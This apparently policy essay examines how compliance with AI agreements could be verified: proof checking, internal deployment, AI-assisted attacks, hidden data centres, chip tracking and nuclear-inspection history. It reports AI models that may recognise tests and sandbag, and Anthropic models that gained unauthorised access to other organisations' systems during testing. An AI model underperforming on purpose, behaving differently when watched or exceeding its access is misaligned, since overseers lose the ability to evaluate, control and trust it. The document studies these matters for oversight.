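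Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the environment as simulated in its reasoning. A model can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was in July when it described real people as simulated. Good behaviour can't be given the same weight if the model may have recognised the test.

### Proofs that anyone can check

AI's closest equivalent to a nuclear test so far comes from mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such work is hard to verify without expert review. The company first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

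By August, OpenAI had a better way to convince outsiders. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions from an internal version of Astra and also gives each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quartz (2026) reports that the files never use "sorry", which Lean users write where a step still lacks a proof. OpenAI released the model about five weeks later, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

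In October the company did the same on a much larger scale. It posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that a computer can check.

A proof in Lean resembles a nuclear test because outsiders can confirm the result with their own equipment, without access to the model or trust in the company. The usual doubts about evaluations also do not apply. A model that recognised a test could deliberately fail to find a proof, but it could not make a false one pass Lean's checker.

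Still, a valid proof does not show which model produced it or how much people helped, whereas the location of an underground explosion usually identifies the state responsible. There is little doubt about the October papers, since no group of mathematicians would plausibly solve hundreds of problems in secret and credit a computer, but a single proof would be weaker evidence.

The larger difference is that OpenAI chose to publish. Seismometers would have detected North Korea's tests even if its government had said nothing. If OpenAI had kept the October manuscripts to itself, outsiders would have had no comparable evidence of what the model could do. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's silence whether it has such a model or how capable it is.

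Published results also reveal little about a model's limits. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the October model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It so made publishable progress on about 9 per cent of them, but more computation might have solved others. The Decoder reported that, after the August results, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success but "didn't spend a lot on each problem".

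Outsiders can correct a company that claims too much. For example, OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. But outsiders cannot correct the record on a model that the company has never mentioned.

Mathematics is also an unusually convenient subject, because publishing a proof is harmless. The equivalent for hacking would be a working attack on real software, which a responsible developer would not publish. The developer could show the attack to a government in private, but other governments would then have to trust that government's account.

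### Use inside the company

A developer can use a model long before the public hears of it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of technology and security companies and withheld it from everyone else because it could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios also learned from an unnamed source that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the public a separate assessment of Anthropic's model. Outsiders learned a good deal in this case, but their information came from an announcement, a leak, and a test that needed the developer's cooperation.

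Outside comparisons usually date a model from its release. The UK institute found that recent open models perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap excludes any time companies spent using the closed models internally before release, so the true lead could be longer.

Developers have discovered some important model behaviours only by watching the models at work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, and it paused access to the model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviours of Mythos Preview also emerged only in monitored internal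 use. An outside tester with brief access would probably have missed them too.

Complete records do not guarantee that anyone will notice what a model has done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some records, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious. The final search makes it unlikely that those records contain another large incident. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover the fourth case, and an outsider would not have had the transcripts to search.

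An important use may also be too small to notice. OpenAI estimated that the tokens behind all ten of its August solutions would have cost about $2,000. A company could spend that much on an afternoon of weapons design or hacking without an unusual electricity bill, although training the model may leave physical traces.

### Attacks that involve AI

A nuclear attack would leave little doubt about the harm or the weapon, and usually little about the attacker. With AI, someone has to notice the harm, establish that AI played a part, and then identify who used it. Investigators may succeed at one of these steps but fail at another.

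Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, officials had said that AI was uncovering many more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Although AI-assisted attacks and the exploitation of software flaws are slightly different things, it seems that attacks of this kind can increase for weeks before a national agency is ready to say so publicly.

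The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. It is therefore hard to tell from the damage whether AI was used, because a skilled human could have used the same flaw to steal the same files. An intrusion by an AI agent leaves nothing like the fission products that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test. Investigators can look for known attack software, and the NCSC named one program, Artex, that was attracting particular attention. But finding out which software or model was used does not show who used it. According to the agency, attackers use cheap open models or buy access through illegal resellers, who separate the user from the account.

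The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October shows that identifying the culprit can be easier than determining AI's role. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's own investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. But the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps didn't require AI.

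The disagreement is partly about definitions. A treaty banning states from using AI to carry out cyberattacks would have to specify whether the ban covers turning a victim's own AI tool against the victim. Otherwise, North Korea could in principle admit the theft and still deny breaking the treaty.

Outages in November led people to suspect a cyberattack that probably never happened. Between the 11th and the 17th, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations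 were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and repairs can cause failures. The director of national intelligence gave this explanation for the National Security Agency's outage.

Each extra step needed to prove a violation weakens a rule on use. In the earlier example of forbidden cyberattacks, victims caught the attacker one time in five. If investigators could prove AI's involvement in only half of the attacks they traced, they would catch violators of an AI-only rule one time in ten. To deter an attack, the penalty would then have to exceed ten times the gain from it.

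### How much of the nuclear asymmetry carries over

Much as with nuclear weapons, outsiders can confirm that an AI capability exists more easily than they can rule it out. A model's success on a hard task shows that it has the ability, while a failure or a developer's silence shows very little. Outsiders do have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because companies that want customers and investors often advertise achievements that a weapons laboratory would keep secret. A government project, or a company building a model it had agreed not to build, would have no such reason to publish.

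The use of AI is mostly harder to detect than the use of nuclear weapons. Some harm from AI will be obvious, but internal deployment may harm nobody at first, and experts can disagree about what AI contributed even to a very large theft. Limits on use would therefore be hard to enforce, though Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect states to accept them more readily than limits on development.

Trials with known answers could show how serious these problems are. The contest run by Taylor and colleagues is a start, but it needs repeating with many more teams and models, including frontier models, to produce reliable rates of missed sandbagging and false accusations. For attacks, organisers could give investigators the records of a few hundred staged intrusions, some by people, some by AI agents and some by both, and count how often the investigators correctly identify which is which. For unreleased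 models, a simpler trial is possible. Analysts could estimate what each leading company's best internal model can do, then compare their estimates with the results when the company eventually releases it. If the estimates were usually close, unreleased models would be much less of a worry, at least for companies that eventually release them.

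## Could a hidden AI project be found in time?

A company can hide a finished model by not releasing it. Training a large one is harder to hide, because it takes buildings, electricity, thousands of chips and staff, and outsiders might notice any of these. They would also have to notice early enough for someone to act, and a training run may take three months, whereas secret nuclear programmes have usually taken years.

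### Cooling equipment

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | How common it is in US commercial buildings |
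|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings have them |

A site with 10,000 chips fits in about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small. Smaller sites look ordinary. Software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better than this software.

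The table also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days using about 32,500 H100s and 50 megawatts, falls inside that range.

### Measuring Horinger from outside

The best recent example of outside measurement is an estimate of the computing power at a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, made the estimate from commercial satellite images and public documents in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

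The images show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye assumed that it held no powerful AI chips and left it out. They found four apparently complete buildings in the other two zones, and calculated from the type, size and number of cooling units that these buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around its fans, a sign that the blades were turning, helped show that three of the four buildings were running.

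Satellite images cannot show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their number from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

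Across that range, the whole site could complete a run of between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with its chips 40 per cent busy. An inspector could therefore be fairly confident that Horinger was large enough to break a limit of 10²⁶, but could not tell from outside whether it had.

Huawei had not hidden Horinger, though. The campus stands in a known data centre district, and public documents describe its equipment. Epoch AI finds sites through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, according to its *Methodology*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites in Epoch's catalogue hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The catalogue covers only large, visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Still, the Horinger estimate is much better evidence that outsiders can measure a site than that they can find one.

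Finding a building may not identify its user either. More than 90 per cent of public data centres rent space to several companies, according to Lawfare. Undeclared chips could also be inside a site that inspectors already know about. Baker suggests comparing the building with its plans to look for secret rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Electricity

A training run uses power day and night, while most businesses use less after they close in the evening. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates whether this difference would reveal hidden chips on the American grid. It includes groups as small as 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, a group that size uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households.

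Parshall divides each electricity customer's average load by its peak load. The ratio is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a training site. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a ratio above 0.9 in a typical month. Inspectors could visit the few buildings with ratios that high.

Utilities have already found hidden loads this way. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the utility BC Hydro. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 farms at the peak, each using about as much power as 16 chips. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Even so, a fifth of the original theft would average 19 megawatts, enough to run and cool about 12,000 H100 chips.

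Chips inside a much larger factory would not stand out on the factory's electricity meter. Parshall instead calculates how many factories and other large users inspectors would need to visit for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. In many scenarios the number is around 30,000 a year, about as many workplaces as America's safety agency inspects. A single large site could be hidden in fewer places. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal that. The estimate favours the evader, since the run would need about 40,000 chips at the 40 per cent utilisation used in the earlier examples.

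All these methods assume that the utility helps. They would suit a government policing its own companies, but a government hiding its own project could falsify the records or generate power off the grid, which Parshall does not analyse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and that some naval reactors produce that much.

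Where permits are public, outsiders can sometimes use them to find a data center's power plant. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch's researchers use permits for gas turbines, including those in Mississippi that supply Colossus 2 across the state border.

### Missing and smuggled chips

Tracking chips from the factory could reveal a hidden project before anyone finds the building, but a register can't include chips that have already disappeared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about thirty times as many as the 90-day run in the example needs. Investigators also may not know where chips are even when they know who owns them.

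A more optimistic estimate comes from AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, most of them in obvious data centres and the rest through sales records. At that rate, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would still be missing.

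The group also estimated how much AI compute a competent Chinese effort could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if the effort began a year before the agreement. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's total. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. These numbers are judgements, and the group says that its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

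Chip smuggling offers some data on detection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Court cases and journalists' investigations account for nearly 300,000, which is less than half the total if the median is right.

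Individual investigations find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 430 H100s at the price MIRI uses. American enforcement is also small for the task. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the estimated profits from just three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded the responsible agency's annual enforcement budget.

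Smuggled chips make a register wrong from the start, because the sales records list a buyer who no longer has them. But the evidence on smuggling may overstate the problem for a treaty that China had joined. CNAS found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers advertise openly because they are evading American law, and the Chinese government could easily find many of them if it wanted to. Its help would be of little use, though, if it was behind the hidden project.

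### Rented chips

A developer can also train a model on chips it does not own. Chinese companies will use about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by ServerNews (2026, in Russian). A register of chip locations would not reveal this use, because each chip would be where its owner said it was, so inspectors would also need to know which customers were using the chips.

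A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a step towards this. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without checks on customers the American government cannot know how China uses compute. Rented chips may be easier to monitor than chips inside China, since their owner keeps billing records and usually has to show them to a government that asks. But the rule could push Chinese developers towards chips at home, where American officials have no such access.

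A customer might split a forbidden run into jobs that each look permissible. Seferis and Fist designed a way for cloud companies to detect this and found that it worked against a range of simulated evaders. They warn that changes in how developers use computers could make it ineffective.

### Training in several places and after the main run

Developers normally keep all the chips for a training run close together because the chips constantly exchange results. Newer methods let separate groups of chips each train a full copy of the model and share updates only occasionally. Using a simulator, Parshall estimated that most of these arrangements add very little computation, although nobody has measured this at frontier scale.

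Spreading a training run across many sites makes satellites less useful because no single site has to be large. It barely affects chip tracking, since the run needs about as many chips as before. It also creates more places where the project could be discovered. If each of 50 sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being found would be 92 per cent.

Developers also improve a model after its main training run, for example by training it further on tasks with checkable answers, or by letting it use more tokens, which greatly improved models' results in the hacking tests. Limiting the main run therefore no longer limits what the finished system can do. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with numerical limits on training. Only MIRI's also sets a numerical limit on later training, at 10²³ operations. From outside, a data centre doing this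 later work may look much like one serving customers.

### A shrinking target

Unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

operations in two years, and 10²⁵ about a month later. Threefold is also the current rate in Parshall's November 2026 paper. For a treaty that restricts AI research, Parshall uses an efficiency gain of 50 per cent a year, which would stretch the tenfold fall to 5.7 years.

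The table applies both rates to the 90-day run.

| Years from now | Chips and power at today's rate | Chips and power with research limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,500 H100s, 50 MW | 32,500 H100s, 50 MW |
| 1 | 10,800 H100s, 17 MW | 21,700 H100s, 33 MW |
| 2 | 3,600 H100s, 5.6 MW | 14,400 H100s, 22 MW |
| 3 | 1,200 H100s, 1.9 MW | 9,600 H100s, 15 MW |
| 5 | 130 H100s, 0.2 MW | 4,300 H100s, 6.6 MW |

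At today's rate, the site would drop below 10 megawatts after about 18 months, and below that level satellite detection becomes unreliable. Research limits would delay this to four years. The 50 per cent figure is an assumption, because no group of governments has restricted AI research and measured the effect. A patient developer could also get below 10 megawatts sooner by training for longer on fewer chips.

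### Copies and warning time

The IAEA's detection deadlines allow for the time a state would need to make a weapon from diverted highly enriched uranium, whereas an AI developer already has the product when training ends. If the model's weights fill two terabytes, someone with an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second business connection could copy them to another country in about four and a half hours.

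If governments discover a nuclear programme late, they can still count the uranium, remove it or bomb the plant. Bombing a data centre destroys the chips but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and no inspection could show that every copy was gone. Shavit's scheme for sampling chips aims to detect a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. That deadline would be reasonable for uranium, but with weights, governments could learn of a violation too late to prevent it.

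Some warning time might remain, because a copied model still needs chips to run on. A few servers may be enough for hacking or advice on a weapon, but a state that wanted to run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model as researchers at once would need large data centres, which are easier to see. Governments would therefore lose the most warning time for dangers that need only a few copies.

A hidden project could steal a model instead of training one. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity, told a US government commission on China in April 2026 that Chinese motives for stealing AI were growing. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders could not try, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Theft leaves none of the usual traces of training on the thief's territory. An agreement to limit development would therefore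 depend partly on how well the permitted developers guarded their weights.

### How fast discovery would have to be

Most published estimates concern how many chips a state could hide, not how long it could hide them. Parshall at least derives a deadline. A very long training run is a bad investment, because someone who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake it. The longest run worth starting is

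T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. For a world under a treaty, Parshall takes growth of 6, 50 and 3 per cent. The logarithms add up to about 0.49, so the longest run lasts about two years. At today's rates, hardware improves 1.37-fold and algorithms threefold each year, which gives eight and a half months even without growth in spending.

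If inspectors have the same chance of discovering the project every month, we can easily calculate how high that chance must be to give 90 per cent confidence of discovery by the deadline.

| Time until training ends | Monthly chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 54% |
| 8.5 months | 24% |
| 24 months | 9% |

Inspectors would have extra months while the developer built the site and collected chips, unless it already had both. Iraq hid its enrichment programme for most of the 1980s, and a five-year delay in detecting the Russian missile was still tolerable. Any of these training runs would take less time than either delay.

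Governments also need time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries, each of which could secretly keep working. The more alike they are, the less time each has to respond to a secret advance. In one version, that time starts at 12 months and shrinks as their compute grows. The countries can then sustain cooperation until month 12.4, compared with month 18.9 in the main example. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that monitoring that is good enough in the first year of a pause could be too slow in the second.

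### Why optimists think it could work

If an agreement lets legal development continue, the growing size of the most capable models is a good reason for optimism. The largest training run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if current trends hold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A run that large would be hard to hide, and a hidden project with a hundredth as many chips would probably fall behind. The argument is weaker for an agreement that freezes the frontier, because it has to keep everyone below a fixed capability, and the compute needed to reach that capability keeps shrinking.

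*Plan A* would let legal compute grow, to keep legal projects larger than secret ones, while tightly limiting progress in algorithms. Its supporters reason that algorithms leak to secret projects but chips do not. *Additional research for Plan A* describes Tom Davidson's objection that this piles up "dry tinder", because participants could quickly turn all the extra chips to the forbidden work if the agreement collapsed. More legal compute therefore makes a small secret project less dangerous, but it makes open withdrawal from the agreement more dangerous.

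People may notice what satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as feasible within a year, and such sources supplied most of the important leads in the nuclear record. Suppose three independent sources each have a 5 per cent chance of exposing a project in any month. Together they would expose 97.5 per cent of projects within two years but only 37 per cent within three months. Extra sources help most against slow projects. The sources are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because a small, disciplined team can reduce the risk of exposure from all three at once.

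Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improve. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is already a thousandth of the highest limit Koopmanschap and Barten list. But lower limits bring more harmless users under inspection and require searches for smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the controls on known chips do. They add that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, only chips that had gone missing before the agreement could supply a hidden project. Starting early would therefore be valuable, because there would be fewer chips that could have gone missing. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman argues that each side would still have to trust the other's opening declaration, and that many of the systems *Plan A* relies on do not exist.

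### Measurements that would decide it

Governments would learn more from a blind trial than from further estimates. Companies could volunteer, say, 30 working data centres of 1 to 50 megawatts, some of them disguised, without telling the search teams where they were. The organisers would record how many months the teams took to find each one and how many other buildings they wrongly reported. If the teams found all 30, governments could be 95 per cent confident that the method finds at least nine in ten sites like these. The teams should also work without help from the local utility, since a hostile government would not let it help them.

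Auditors could also choose a few thousand chips at random from manufacturers' sales records and ask to see each one. If they could not find 2 per cent of the sample, that would suggest about 400,000 of the 20.2 million chips were missing. Some of those would have been scrapped or misfiled, so the figure would be an upper estimate of the number hidden, but it would be based on measurement, unlike today's guesses.

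The remaining number to measure is how fast the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability falls, counting work done after the main training run. Researchers could measure this by repeatedly finding the least compute needed to reach the same score on a fixed set of hacking tasks. If a blind trial showed that teams took a year to find a 10-megawatt site, and training a forbidden model there took six months, inspectors would usually arrive after someone could have copied the weights.

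## Would states accept the inspection that confirmation needs?

Searches from outside would probably miss a small site until it was too late. Governments that want to confirm compliance with a limit on AI will therefore need inspectors inside known data centres and the right to visit suspicious buildings at short notice. Nuclear negotiators argued about that kind of access for four decades before the superpowers let each other's inspectors live beside their missile factories.

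### A plan to own the dangerous plants

Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked a group of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was its most influential member. In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published that March, the consultants agreed unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons enforced only by inspection offered no prospect of security.

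Under such a ban, countries could still mine uranium and run reactors for peaceful purposes, so inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the material it produced. Each government would suspect its rivals of using the permitted work to get closer to a bomb, and would be tempted to do the same. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want careers as policemen.

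The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants, leaving national governments only the harmless work. This would make inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own soil.

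Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons before discussing controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. That December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

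Each side's preferred order would have left the other exposed during the transition. An AI agreement could stall in the same way if China had to open its data centres before the United States accepted any limit, or the reverse. But the episode is weaker evidence against inspection itself, because Stalin was already building a bomb and probably no version of the plan would have stopped him.

### Three inspections or seven

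By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some doubtful events. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

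To see how much the difference mattered, suppose Soviet territory produced 50 doubtful events a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which to visit.

| Secret tests among 50 doubtful events | Chance of visiting at least one with 3 inspections | Chance with 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 3 | 17% | 37% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 81% |

Real inspectors would have done better by starting with the most suspicious events. Even so, an American sceptic could rightly say that seven visits would usually miss a single test, and a Soviet official could rightly say that three were enough to deter a serious test programme.

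The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and how much they could see. Khrushchev regarded inspection as a cover for spying, and by the summer he had withdrawn the offer of three inspections. The treaty signed that August did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how much inspection states can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction, and could return to declared sites at short notice, initially up to 20 times a year.

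Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans needed to check what left it. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how they X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. The Americans stayed for about two decades, first under the INF Treaty and later under START.

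X-ray machines had existed since long before 1963, but Soviet policy had since changed. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end an expensive competition and was willing to admit inspectors to do it. The 1987 INF Treaty also banned a whole class of missiles, so inspectors who found one did not have to determine its purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had wanted the same advantage from international ownership.

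The United States also limited the inspection it would accept. Early in 1987 it had asked for far wider inspection rights, including visits to undeclared sites. When the Soviet Union unexpectedly seemed ready to agree, American officials scaled back the demand, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right to enter American weapons plants and intelligence facilities.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

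Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for such retreats in their 2020 article "Why Arms Control Is So Rare". A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to know that the rival is complying. But what it sees may also help it win a later war. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles has also learned where the base is. A deal is possible only if

least access that would expose cheating ≤ most access the inspected state can tolerate

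and for many weapons no level of access meets both conditions.

States can reasonably suspect inspectors of spying. Vaynman (2021) notes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and that both governments quietly accepted this. A state might even worry about what the dust on an inspector's shoes could reveal.

Checking compliance by satellite exposes nothing extra, since satellites photograph a rival's bases whether or not there is a treaty. The first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites. States can also accept almost unlimited access where they have little to hide. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which both superpowers signed, bans nuclear explosions on the continent and lets observers go anywhere on it at any time.

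Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies fall outside these easy cases by comparing missiles in silos with biological weapons, as Daley recounts. Silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The ban on biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, although disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed to that failure.

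A large AI data centre has some features of each. Like a silo, it is big and fixed in place, but the same chips may serve customers one week and an intelligence agency the next. To check the size of a training run, an inspector might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they have been. That information would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

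### Who decides what is adequate

A government that knows an instrument's error rate exactly must still decide how much error to accept. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley summarises it, treats "adequate" verification as a political choice within limits set by the science. For example, decoupling was a real technique for muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that decoupling would work well and that any remaining chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it was to do and what a state would lose if caught cheating.

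This argument later helped to defeat the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the US Senate, which has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. In October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 voted against it. Many opponents said the monitoring network could miss small tests, though some also wanted the United States to stay free to test.

American officials had found a more workable standard in the 1980s. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate that verification of the INF Treaty was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, so verification could meet this standard even if inspectors missed them. A single hidden training run might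 matter far more. If so, Nitze's standard would require inspectors to catch nearly every one.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that these familiar problems make one another worse in AI. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs and companies would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask to visit when something did not match.

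A government that fears espionage would restrict what the technical body can collect, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the deal in the rival state would use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which would increase the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because software that finds a hidden training run in a mass of records can also find other secrets in them. A government must also worry about what a rival's future models could extract from data it hands over today.

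Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder. In terms of the condition above, better analysis lets a monitor expose cheating with less access, but it also reduces the access a state can tolerate. Agreement becomes harder only if the access a state can tolerate falls faster than the access the monitor needs, and nobody has measured either. In 2021, Vaynman reached a similarly mixed conclusion about AI and other new monitoring tools, with what she called considerable pessimism.

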